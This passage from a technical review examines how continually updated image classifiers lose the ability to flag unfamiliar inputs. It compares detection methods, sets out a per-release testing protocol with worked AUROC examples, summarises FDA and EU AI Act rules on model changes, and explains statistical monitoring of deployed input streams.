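With five tasks and an α_min of 0.5, the widths are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. During training, each image's task is known. At test time, the system uses the width of the task whose key is most similar to the image. For an unknown image, this is the task it most resembles, and so the one most likely to accept it by mistake.

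The detector then rescales the similarity to the closest key from the range [−1, 1] to [0, 1] and multiplies it by the confidence. Suppose two images both have a confidence of 0.9, but their similarities are 0.6 and 0.2. The rescaled similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, which give scores of 0.72 and 0.54.

The next table shows results for the 200 bird species, averaged over sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks.

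| Last layer | FPR@95, confidence only | FPR@95, with keys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| KAN, same width for all tasks | 63.5% | 58.5% | 78.4% |
| KAN, narrow for all tasks | 60.1% | – | 76.1% |
| KAN, widths learned in training | 64.7% | – | 78.2% |
| TA-KAN, narrower for older tasks | 58.0% | 55.8% | 78.0% |

The full method reduced the FPR@95 from 63.5% to 55.8%. Narrowing every response improved detection but lowered accuracy by more than two points. TA-KAN avoided most of that drop by narrowing only the responses for older tasks. Letting the network learn the widths did not help. The usual training loss covers only known classes, so it does not favour widths that exclude unknown images.

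TA-KAN with keys clearly did best with 5 and 20 tasks. With 10 tasks, its FPR@95 was worse than that of the uniform KAN layer with keys (68.3% compared with 63.2%), though its AUROC was still slightly higher (82.0% compared with 81.6%).

Gains were also smaller on ImageNet-R, where the full method lowered the FPR@95 by 1 to 3 points. With 20 tasks the reduction was 1.4 points, and the uniform KAN layer's result had a standard deviation of 7.8 between runs. Udayangani and colleagues point out that narrow responses can pick up the small details that distinguish bird species, but may reject familiar objects when their appearance varies a great deal, as between a sketch and a sculpture of the same object. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, applying He and Zhu's logit correction, which needs no special training, to the uniform layer gave a slightly lower FPR@95 than TA-KAN (34.0% compared with 34.5%).

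TA-KAN stores no old images and adds less than 1% to training and response time compared with an ordinary last layer. Its main practical difficulty is that the formula for the widths needs the total number of tasks in advance. Udayangani and colleagues suggest giving any further tasks the full width. But in a system with monthly releases and no planned end, more and more tasks would share that width, and the older ones among them would lose the protection the method is supposed to provide.

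### Separate parameters for each task

Old class averages go out of date because later training changes the features. Some networks prevent this by reserving part of their parameters for each task. *Hard attention to the task*, a method from 2018, learns a mask that marks the units each task relies on, and later training cannot change the weights that feed those units. If the first task uses 30 of a layer's 100 units, training on the second can change only the weights that feed the other 70. The system applies the first task's mask to compute that task's features again.

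This suits distance-based detectors well. With a protected network, the two inputs in the earlier Mahalanobis example would keep their scores of −1 and −10 under the first task's mask after any number of updates. A class learned later would have its average in a different feature space, so that average could not lie close to the first class's average.

The correct mask for a new input is unknown, so the system tries them all. Each task has its own small classifier, called a head, and each head has an OOD detector that scores how well the input fits that task. The system takes its label from the head with the highest score and flags the input if every score is low.

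Each new head is another chance to accept an unknown input, so crowding can return in another form. If every head wrongly accepts 5% of unknown inputs and their mistakes are independent, at least one of ten heads will accept about 40% of them. The system also processes each input once per task, and the masks gradually use up the network's free units unless engineers add more.

#### With and without stored images

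MORE, a 2022 method by Kim, Liu and Ke, combined masks with a replay buffer. It inserted small trainable modules (adapters) into a frozen pre-trained network and protected them with masks. Each head had an extra "OOD" output, trained on buffered images of other tasks. After every new task, MORE also retrained the earlier heads to reject the new classes. The final score was the softmax probabilities multiplied by a coefficient based on the Mahalanobis distance.

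*Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the stored images are necessary. Its method, BUILD, keeps MORE's masked adapters and separate heads but trains each head only on its own task, with no extra output and no retraining of earlier heads. It then uses an existing detector, such as the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance, to choose between the heads and reject unknown inputs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, BUILD matched or beat methods with a buffer at classifying known images and rejecting unknown ones. Its results also varied less across detection scores than MORE's did.

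This is encouraging for systems that must delete old data, because a detector can store class averages without storing the images. But each of BUILD's heads is trained without the other heads' classes, so training does not make their scores comparable. If one head usually gives its own images an energy score of 8 and another usually gives its own a 3, the model will choose the first head too often. Gupta and colleagues found that the approach works when engineers apply the detectors appropriately, so the choice of detector still matters.

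MORE did worse in separate tests by Udayangani and colleagues. On the bird photos, their version of MORE, with 1,000 stored images, had an average FPR@95 of 70.8%, worse than the 63.5% of the uniform KAN layer without stored images. They did not test BUILD.

Protecting the features is also not enough by itself, as DynamicER's near-chance detection after 20 tasks showed.

### Detecting unknown inputs and detecting errors

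Training for OOD detection can make a model worse at recognising its own mistakes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues studied this in *RCL* (2024), using a network that learned all 100 CIFAR-100 classes at once. They trained it with CRL, which makes a network more confident on images it has labelled correctly more often during training. They then fine-tuned it with LogitNorm for ten epochs on the same classes, so only the training objective changed.

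| Training | AUROC, OOD images | AUROC, own errors |
|---|---|---|
| CRL only | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CRL and LogitNorm together | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| CRL, then LogitNorm | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| CRL, then LogitNorm with RCL | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved OOD detection by 12 points but lowered error detection by 2.4 points. Classification accuracy held steady, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the loss. Unknown images had higher average confidence than known images that the network mislabelled when the objective was CRL, and lower average confidence when it was LogitNorm.

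Zhu and colleagues' remedy, RCL, treats error detection as an ability the network could forget. It penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does, and averages the network's weights over all fine-tuning epochs. This kept about three-quarters of the gain in OOD detection and reduced the loss in error detection to 0.8 points. On a test with equal numbers of errors and unknown images, RCL raised the AUROC for detecting either kind from 84.2% to 87.7%.

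The conflict could matter more in a model that learns in stages, because such models make many more errors on old classes. In OpenCIL, iCaRL's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.1%. At that accuracy, a perfect OOD detector would accept every image from a known class, and about 40% of those images would have the wrong label. BER may make this worse because it raises the scores of stored old images whether or not the network still labels them correctly. Miao and colleagues did not measure error detection, and Zhu and colleagues did not add classes, so the size of the effect in an updated model is unknown.

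### What each method requires

The data that a system can keep rules out some methods before performance comes into it.

| Method | Old images | Outlier data | Training for detection | Main network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BER | Stored sample | None; it blends new images | 10 epochs for a second last layer | Any; frozen during this step |
| LogitNorm | Only if the continual-learning method needs them | None | Changes the main loss | Trainable |
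| Outlier Exposure | Only if the continual-learning method needs them | Large outside set | Adds outliers to the main training | Trainable |
| PixMix | Only if the continual-learning method needs them | Fractal pictures | Alters the training images | Trainable |
| TA-KAN | None | None | Prompts, keys and last layer | Frozen and pre-trained |
| MORE | Stored sample | Images of other tasks | Adapters and heads, plus retraining of old heads | Frozen and pre-trained |
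| BUILD | None | None | Adapters and one head per task | Frozen and pre-trained |
| RCL | Training data for known classes; a tenth can be enough | None | 10 epochs of fine-tuning | Trainable |

iNaturalist keeps its photos, so it could try BER without putting the accuracy of a release at risk. A hospital that has to delete its images after training could not, but TA-KAN or BUILD would be possible. Outlier Exposure makes most sense for a system that already uses simple replay and can keep its outliers separate from future classes.

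The choice of network may matter more than any of these methods. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the frozen pre-trained network that Udayangani and colleagues used had an AUROC of 89.3% with an ordinary last layer and plain confidence. TA-KAN with keys raised this only to 90.0%. Gupta and colleagues also used ten tasks, but trained a small network on CIFAR-100 itself. Their best continual-learning result with any of the three training methods was 72.1%, 17 points below the ordinary pre-trained network. That gap is more than twice the largest gain from LogitNorm, Outlier Exposure or PixMix. Even the network that kept all its data reached only 74.5% without these methods. However, the two studies chose their unknown classes differently, and the pre-training data may have included similar objects, in which case those classes were not truly unknown.

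## Checking each new version before release

None of the repairs and training methods described so far works reliably enough for engineers to assume that a new version will detect unfamiliar inputs as well as the old one did. They have to measure detection before every release. Testing accuracy on old and new classes isn't enough, because that test contains no unfamiliar inputs.

### Why an accuracy test is not enough

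After an update, a model can still label a familiar input correctly but give it a lower score than an unfamiliar one, as in the two-class example. An accuracy test would miss this no matter how many images it contained, because it checks only the labels of known images.

The iCaRL network that lost 35 points of AUROC on its first task would have passed an accuracy test on that task. ElAraby and colleagues also criticise testing detection only at the end of a sequence of updates, because it doesn't show how the damage built up. A team that tested a deployed system this way would discover the damage several releases too late.

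### A test for each release

Engineers can build a release test from two research protocols and medical-device guidance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers compare a modified device with both the original and the last modified version. The research protocols provide the measurements, but they were designed to compare methods, so using them to approve or block a release is an inference.

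| Step | Published basis | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep fixed ID images, grouped by when the model learned their classes | ElAraby and colleagues test each task separately after every update | Using release dates as the groups |
| 2. Keep several sets of OOD images | ElAraby and colleagues use similar and very different images | Choosing sets to suit the product |
| 3. Remove classes from the OOD sets once the model learns them | Gupta and colleagues count a class as OOD only until the model learns it | Applying this rule to outside image sets |
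| 4. Measure AUROC and FPR@95 for each group | ElAraby and colleagues define AUROC for each task | Measuring with the old detector settings first |
| 5. Refit the detector's statistics and thresholds, then measure again | Gupta and colleagues recalibrate after every task | Refitting on images from every group |
| 6. Compare each group with earlier versions | FDA recommends this for device performance | Applying it to OOD detection |

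#### Choosing the images

iNaturalist could hold back some photos of every taxon and group them by the release that added the taxon. Each group needs enough photos to give a stable result. If the true AUROC is 80% and the OOD set has 1,000 images, a standard approximation puts the typical error at about 6 points with 20 known images in the group and about 1 point with 1,000. Running the same images through both versions helps, because some of the error is common to both and cancels in the comparison.

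The test images have to stay out of training, the replay buffer and the detector's calibration data. Even then, engineers who reuse them every month may gradually tune the model to them. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. One way is to reserve a second test set only for confirming decisions.

Some of the OOD images should resemble the known classes. For CIFAR-10, ElAraby and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as "near" sets, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photos of places as "far" ones. iNaturalist's near set could contain taxa with too few records to be included, and its far set could contain photos without plants or animals. Results should be reported separately for each set, because in OpenCIL one method's AUROC differed by 30 points between image sets.

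#### Removing classes that the model has learned

An OOD set goes out of date when a release adds one of its classes. Suppose a set has 1,000 images, and 100 of them show a worm that the new version has learned to recognize. The old version had an AUROC of 80% against the whole set. The new version still has 80% against the other 900 images, but it scores the worms like any other known class, so its AUROC against them is 50%. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. The 3-point drop comes entirely from the worm images, which the new version correctly treats as known.

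Engineers therefore need to remove the worms and recalculate the old version's result on the remaining 900 images, so that they compare both versions on the same test. The worm photos can become ID test images for the newest group if the model did not train on them. Photos of classes that a release drops, such as the 288 or more taxa that iNaturalist removed in version 2.6, would become OOD images.

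#### Refitting the detector

Engineers can first test the detector on the new model with its old settings, which shows how it would perform if they released the model and left the detector alone. They can then refit the detector and test it again to see how much of any drop in performance came from outdated settings.

Gupta and colleagues calibrate each detector with data from the current task. For detectors with adjustable settings, such as temperature scaling, the new settings replace the old ones. This is reasonable in a benchmark for systems that keep little old data, but it could favour the newest classes. A company that keeps its old images should use some from every group. At least for TOOD, these images can be chosen at random. When ElAraby and colleagues replaced random calibration images with ones typical of their class, the average AUROC changed by only 0.02 points.

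TOOD also needs a new threshold after each release because it places all scores on the scale of the newest group. Using another group as the reference barely changed AUROC in the TOOD paper's tests.

The FPR@95 for a group assumes a threshold set for that group alone. This helps compare groups, but a system that uses one threshold for all groups will have a different error rate in use. Engineers should also record the share of each group that the actual threshold rejects and the share of OOD images it accepts.

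### How the average can conceal a failure

Suppose a model knows three groups of classes, and an update adds a fourth. Four OOD images have energy scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in both versions. The table gives the scores of four test images from each known group.

| Group | Scores, old version | AUROC, old version | Scores, new version | AUROC, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 9, 7, 7, 5 | 75.0% | 7, 5, 5, 3 | 50.0% |
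| Second | 9, 7, 7, 5 | 75.0% | 9, 7, 7, 5 | 75.0% |
| Third | 9, 9, 7, 5 | 81.3% | 9, 9, 7, 5 | 81.3% |
| Newest | – | – | 11, 11, 9, 9 | 100.0% |
| Average | | 77.1% | | 76.6% |

In the old version, the oldest group's images score higher than the OOD images in 12 of 16 pairs, or 75%. After the update, every score in the group is 2 lower, and the group's images score higher in only 8 of the 16 pairs, so detection for this group is no better than chance.

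The average falls by only half a point because it now includes the new group, which has a perfect result. The average over just the three groups common to both versions would fall from 77.1% to 68.8%, a drop that is harder to overlook but still much smaller than the oldest group's 25-point loss. If the update lowered all the logits for the oldest group by 2, every label would also stay the same, so the accuracy test would not detect the change.

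The overall rejection rate also hides the update's effect on the oldest group. A threshold of 4.5 accepts all the known images before the update and 15 of 16 (94%) afterwards, but the rejected image is one of only four in the oldest group, so that group's rejection rate is 25%.

#### Deciding whether to release

The research protocols don't specify how large a drop should block a release. The FDA recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria in advance, which would also prevent engineers from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results.

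Comparing each release only with the previous version can let small losses accumulate. If the limit is 3 points and each release loses 2, ten releases can all pass while the total loss reaches 20 points. Compared with the original version, the second release would fail because the total loss would already be 4 points. For classes added later, the natural baseline is the version that introduced them, as in the measure of OOD forgetting. A failure does not necessarily mean that the engineers updated the model badly, because some of the long-term fall may come from the longer class list.

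Testing many groups also produces false failures. Ten groups and six OOD sets make 60 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of failing when nothing has changed, three will fail on average. Engineers can check these failures on the reserve images before rejecting the version.

Variation between training runs matters less when checking a release than in research. On CIFAR-10, ElAraby and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.3 points in the energy score's average AUROC across three runs, which makes small differences between methods hard to trust. But a company releases one particular trained model, and if that model is worse, its users are affected even if the cause was an unlucky run.

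### Running the old version beside the new one

The fixed test sets cover only the inputs that engineers thought to include, so engineers can also run both versions on recent user inputs and look for disagreements. This comparison requires no labels, and people then have to examine only the inputs on which the versions differ.

Raw scores are a poor way to compare versions because an update can shift them all. Ranking each score among those of known test images works better. For example, if a photo's energy score falls from 12 to 7 but the photo scores higher than about 40% of known images in both versions, the drop only reflects an overall shift in scores. If another photo falls from 12 to 4 and now scores higher than only 1% of known images, someone should look at it.

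When the old and new versions disagree about a photo, the direction of the change suggests what to check. If the photo was accepted and is now flagged, the update may have damaged detection for an old class. A change from flagged to accepted may mean that the update added the right class or made the model overconfident. With a detector on iNaturalist's classifier, photos of *Lumbricus rubellus* should have gone from flagged to accepted in version 2.1, while photos of a worm species still missing from the classifier's list should have stayed flagged.

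Shire and Kim ran the same harmless prompts through both versions and found a fifteenfold rise in false alarms that hardly showed in AUROC. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will rerun available patient data on an updated model and whether they plan to tell people when the results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

However, comparing the new version with the old one detects only changes in behaviour. If both versions confidently give the missing worm the same wrong name, the comparison does not reveal the error. It therefore cannot replace a test on images that engineers know to be unfamiliar.

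### Using a separate frozen detector

Another option is to run a distance-based detector on a separate frozen network, so that updating the main model cannot change the detector's scores. If the reference data also stay the same, a given photo gets the same score every month, and an old threshold still flags the same photos.

The detector's list of known classes also stays the same, so it would keep flagging *Lumbricus rubellus* after the main model had learned to recognise it. Engineers can add the new class's average to the reference data without retraining the network, as Kaymak and colleagues did with DINOv2. But crowding can still occur as the list grows, so the detector needs testing at every release.

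The frozen detector also has no information about what the main model has forgotten. Suppose the main model mislabels 200 of 1,000 photos from the oldest group after an update. The detector still recognises the group and flags 5% of its photos, whether or not the main model labels them correctly. It would flag about 10 of the 200 mislabelled photos and accept the other 190, which would mislead an operator who treats acceptance as a sign that the label is reliable.

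A system could use both detectors and flag an input if either does. If each wrongly flags 5% of known inputs and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag about 9.8%, so engineers would have to adjust both thresholds to flag fewer inputs and keep the combined rate at 5%. They would then need to check that the combination still catches more unknown inputs than the better detector alone.

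The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Kaymak and colleagues used the same frozen network to label images and to detect unknown ones, so they did not test whether a frozen network can detect unknown images for a separate model that keeps changing.

### Rules on changing a released model

#### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can instead describe its intended changes in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

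The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It can cover both manual and automatic updates. For automatic updates, FDA suggests limiting how far the model may change. The guidance is not binding, but the plans are based on a law that Congress passed in 2022.

After each modification, the manufacturer tests the new version on separate data against the criteria in the plan. If the version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the change. If the version passes, the manufacturer updates the device's labelling, tells users what they need to know and monitors the device in use. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

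Adding a class can fall outside such a plan. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan allows retraining to find more of them. The manufacturer then retrains it to identify collapsed lungs too. The new function works as well as the old one, but the plan did not include it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. It could therefore be hard to add classes gradually, as in continual learning research, under a plan written to improve performance on an existing task.

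The December 2024 guidance does not mention OOD detection. The closest it comes is a question about which "challenging cases (i.e., cases outside the norm)" the manufacturer will test. A manufacturer could answer with unusual images of known conditions, which the model should still handle, without testing any unknown inputs. However, FDA recommends testing any specification that a change might unintentionally affect, which would include the detector's performance if the manufacturer listed it among the device's specifications.

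FDA issued a newer version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It describes the same three parts. It also covers when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Most manufacturers of AI devices were not using these plans, according to a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, which RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

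#### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. After a "substantial modification", Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

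Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, including against errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article does not specifically require systems to detect unfamiliar inputs. But if a provider relies on an OOD detector to meet the robustness requirement, an unplanned update that breaks the detector could affect compliance. The update could then count as a substantial modification, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

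## Monitoring inputs after release

Once a version is in use, engineers can watch for single inputs that look unfamiliar or test whether the whole stream of inputs has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats these as separate problems, and a score that works poorly for one can work well for the other. Both checks usually rely on the model's own scores, so an update can trigger an alarm about the stream even when users are sending the same inputs as before.

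### One input or the whole stream

Suppose the energy scores of ordinary photos follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Then a popular phone changes its image processing, and the average falls to 7.8. The change is almost impossible to detect from a single photo. A random earlier photo scores higher than a random later one 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed, and a threshold that used to flag 5% of photos now flags 6.1%.

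Averages over many photos vary much less than single scores. The typical error of an average over n photos is 2/√n.

| Photos averaged | Typical error of the average | Drop of 0.2, in typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

Chance often produces a drop of one typical error but almost never a drop of ten. The calculation assumes the photos are independent. If users upload near-identical photos in batches of ten, 10,000 photos provide little more information about the stream than 1,000 independent ones would.

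Monitoring the stream does not replace the detector for single inputs. If one photo of an unlisted worm scores 0, it lowers an average over 10,000 photos by only 0.0008. An alarm about the stream also does not identify which labels to withhold, and it may have a harmless cause, such as more photos of flowers in spring.

### False alarms on release day

If an update lowers the average score of ordinary photos from 8 to 7, a monitor still set to a baseline of 8 will register a drop of about 16 standard errors over the next 1,000 photos. The inputs have not changed, but the alarm looks the same as one caused by a large change in them. A real change in the inputs that began the same week would be hard to separate from the effect of the update.

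Each version therefore needs its own baseline. Engineers can store a random sample of recent inputs, run it through the new version before release and compare later traffic with those scores. If the sample also averages 7, the update explains the drop. The balanced test sets used to check a release are less suitable, because users photograph common species far more often than rare ones. The first week of traffic after the release is a poor baseline too, since any real change during that week would be counted as normal. iNaturalist would need separate baselines for its website and its phone app, which run different versions.

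Running the old version beside the new one for a few weeks also helps show whether the inputs have changed. If the old version's scores stay level while the new version's scores differ, the inputs have probably not changed. Teams can also monitor quantities that do not depend on the model, such as image brightness, file size and location, or the features of a separate frozen network. Releasing a new version does not change these quantities, but they can miss input changes that affect the model.

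### Comparing windows of data

A two-sample test compares a window of recent scores with a set of reference scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value. If 30% of reference scores but 45% of recent scores lie below 7, the gap at 7 is 0.15. With 1,000 scores in each set, the largest gap would exceed about 0.061 by chance 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.15 is strong evidence of a change.

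The drop from 8 to 7.8 produces a true gap of only 0.04. A test with 1,000 scores in each set would often miss it. With 10,000 in each, the limit falls to 0.019 and the test would nearly always detect it. Larger windows take longer to fill, so engineers have to trade sensitivity against speed.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that runs one independent test a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 79% chance of at least one within 30 days. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) accounts for this in a sliding-window KS test by recording the largest gap over the whole monitoring period. The threshold still needs tuning for each classifier, which is one reason the paper turns to a sequential test.

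### Tests that engineers can check at any time

Sequential tests let engineers check the result after every input without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. Conformal test martingales use imaginary bets to do this. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that first ranks each new score among reference scores to get a p-value, which is roughly the share of scores at least as strange as the new one. If 29 of 999 reference photos look at least as strange as a new photo, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03, because the new photo is counted too. When nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

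An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. A bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p after each input, where p is that input's p-value, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1 and the gambler cannot expect to gain. If the stream changes and the p-values average 0.3, the average factor is 1.2. Wealth would pass 20 after 17 inputs if every factor were 1.2, but real p-values vary, which slows the growth.

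The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If nothing has changed, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α (Ville's inequality). If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20 and stopped there, gamblers would hold more on average than the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game.

#### Choosing the reference scores

Standard conformal martingales rank each score among all the earlier ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a change, the new kind of input enters the comparison sample and makes later inputs look less unusual. A fixed reference set avoids this problem, but it can be unrepresentative by chance. If its scores happen to be slightly low, ordinary inputs will keep ranking above the middle, and the martingale could grow large even though nothing has changed.

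The predictive-rank paper accounts for reusing one fixed reference set by calculating how likely each rank is given the earlier ranks, and using those probabilities to keep the bets fair. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method that instead applies a penalty to every bet, in proportion to the uncertainty about the reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* also reuses one fixed set but does not prove that its guarantee still holds when it does so, so its false-alarm rates are supported only by experiments.

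The fee limits how small a change the monitor can find. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a standard formula puts the uncertainty at

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.043

A steady bet gains only if the average rank moves away from 0.5 by more than the uncertainty due to the limited reference set. The drop from 8 to 7.8 moves the average rank by 0.028, which is too little for the gambler to expect a profit, however long the monitor runs. With 4,000 reference scores, the uncertainty falls to 0.021, and a steady bet would slowly gain. Adding reference scores can therefore help more than running the monitor longer when the change is small.

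#### Changes that come late

Every bet carries a fee, so a gambler who bets during a long quiet period loses wealth and has to win it back after the change. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, the earlier method took a median of 24 inputs to detect an immediate change and 216 to detect the same change after 4,000 normal inputs. Their method divides the starting wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler keeps its share until its starting time, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of the quiet period. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same lasting limit on false alarms can have a delay that grows more slowly than logarithmically.

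The test of the new method used the entropy scores of an image classifier, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before heavily corrupted ones began to arrive. The new method detected the change after a median of 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Within 100 corrupted images, it had detected 82% of the changes, while the older tests had detected none.

The guarantee applies when inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the reference set, and one fixed function computes the scores. A model update replaces that function, so the test has to restart with reference scores from the new version. Each restart adds another risk of a false alarm. With twelve releases a year and a 5% risk each, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm could reach 46% if the tests are independent. Limiting the risk to 0.42% per release would keep the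 yearly total to 5%, but it would raise the alarm level from 20 to 240. In the simplified betting example, reaching that level takes 31 inputs instead of 17.

The method's memory use grows with the square of the number of inputs. The largest run Liu and colleagues timed had 12,000 inputs, so a busy service would probably have to monitor a sample of its traffic.

### Harmless and harmful changes

A test that detects any change will also react to harmless ones. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas found that conformal martingales do not generally distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Even when a shift cut accuracy by more than 10%, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of runs.

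WATCH is designed to avoid raising alarms about changes that the system can adjust to. It runs one test on the inputs alone. If that test detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to the reference data that resemble the new inputs, and its main test then checks whether predictions still fit. An alarm from the main test alone suggests that the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed. If both tests detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to help. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary conformal test raised an alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly brighter than usual. WATCH did not, but it did raise an alarm when 70% were severely altered.

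Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detected a change they made to the relation between inputs and labels in data from a US survey of medical spending. WATCH needed 115.8 data points on average, compared with 536.6 for a test that tracked prediction errors directly under the same 1% limit on false alarms. An ordinary conformal martingale needed 114.8, so WATCH's advantage over it is that it avoids unnecessary alarms. WATCH's main test needs correct labels, which many deployed systems receive late or never.

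### Monitoring a model that adapts during use

A model that adapts with every batch has no fixed version to use as a baseline. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) therefore monitor the model's error rate, which they estimate from its confidence instead of from labels. After each adaptation step, they run the model on 1,000 labelled images kept from before release and choose a new confidence threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. A fixed threshold would fail because methods such as TENT make the model more confident over time.

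For classification errors, the monitor's lower limit on the error rate is roughly

share of incoming images below the threshold − share of the labelled images that were below it but correctly classified

If the model has low confidence on 40% of incoming images, and it classified 10% of the labelled images correctly but with low confidence, its error rate on the incoming images is at least about 30%. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error and raises an alarm when the result exceeds an upper estimate of the original error rate by 5 percentage points.

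Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods. With severe noise on ImageNet photos, it went off in fewer than 25 steps for all four, and it did not go off on clean photos. It also detected when a model had collapsed into giving every image the same label. It failed under severe shifts with methods that adapt only the last layer, until the researchers replaced confidence with the distance to the nearest class template. They allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

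The lower limit is valid only if the share of correct answers with low confidence does not rise too much after release, which engineers cannot check without labels. Confident errors leave the limit valid but too low, so the monitor can fail to raise an alarm. An unknown class would have this effect if entropy minimisation had trained the model to label it confidently.

The monitor also averages errors over the whole period since release, which slows its response to a late failure. Suppose the error rate is 15% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 50%. The average would take another 167 steps to pass 20%, even if the monitor received every correct label. The severe-noise test did not involve this delay because the noise was present from the start.

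### Detectors that learn from the inputs they meet

The kinds of unfamiliar input a system receives depend on where it is used. A hospital's scanner, for example, will produce unusual scans but no everyday photographs. In *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila propose updating the detector in rounds so that it learns which unfamiliar inputs occur where it is deployed.

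The CSO method starts with a detector built only from familiar images. In each round, the current detector labels a small batch of new, unlabelled images as familiar or unknown, and the next detector trains on those labels. While few images have been flagged as unknown, CSO scores an image mainly by comparing its distance from familiar images with its distance from flagged ones. As more are flagged, the score relies more on a neural network trained to separate the two groups. The network's share of the score is the number of flagged images divided by 300, capped at 100%, so 30 flagged images give it a 10% share.

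The table compares CSO with a Mahalanobis detector that never updates. The results are averages over all rounds.

| Familiar images | Unknown images | Rounds | AUROC, fixed | AUROC, CSO | FPR@95, fixed | FPR@95, CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy chest X-rays | Diseased chests, 20% of each batch | 10 of 50 images | 85.3% | 90.9% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| X-rays of fingers | Other parts of the arm, 10% | 5 of 100 images | 90.8% | 91.8% | 47.0% | 37.5% |
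| Healthy retinas | Severe diabetic damage, 10% | 5 of 50 images | 78.1% | 83.1% | 71.4% | 61.9% |

Some of the gain may come from CSO's better starting detector, which beat the Mahalanobis detector by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 before any updates. But CSO also kept improving on the chest X-rays as it saw more images. Learning after release doesn't always help, since four of the six other learning methods compared had a lower average AUROC than the fixed detector.

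Wrong flags are one likely reason. In a batch of 100 images, 10 of them unknown, a detector with an FPR@95 of 47% flags about 5.3 of the unknown images and 5% of the 90 familiar ones, or 4.5. Nearly half of the images the next detector learns as unknown are therefore familiar. If only 1% of images were unknown, about 90% of the flags would be wrong. Consistent with this, Doorenbos and colleagues found that learning methods benefited from a higher share of unknown images. CSO relabels all its stored images in every round, so a later detector can correct an early mistake.

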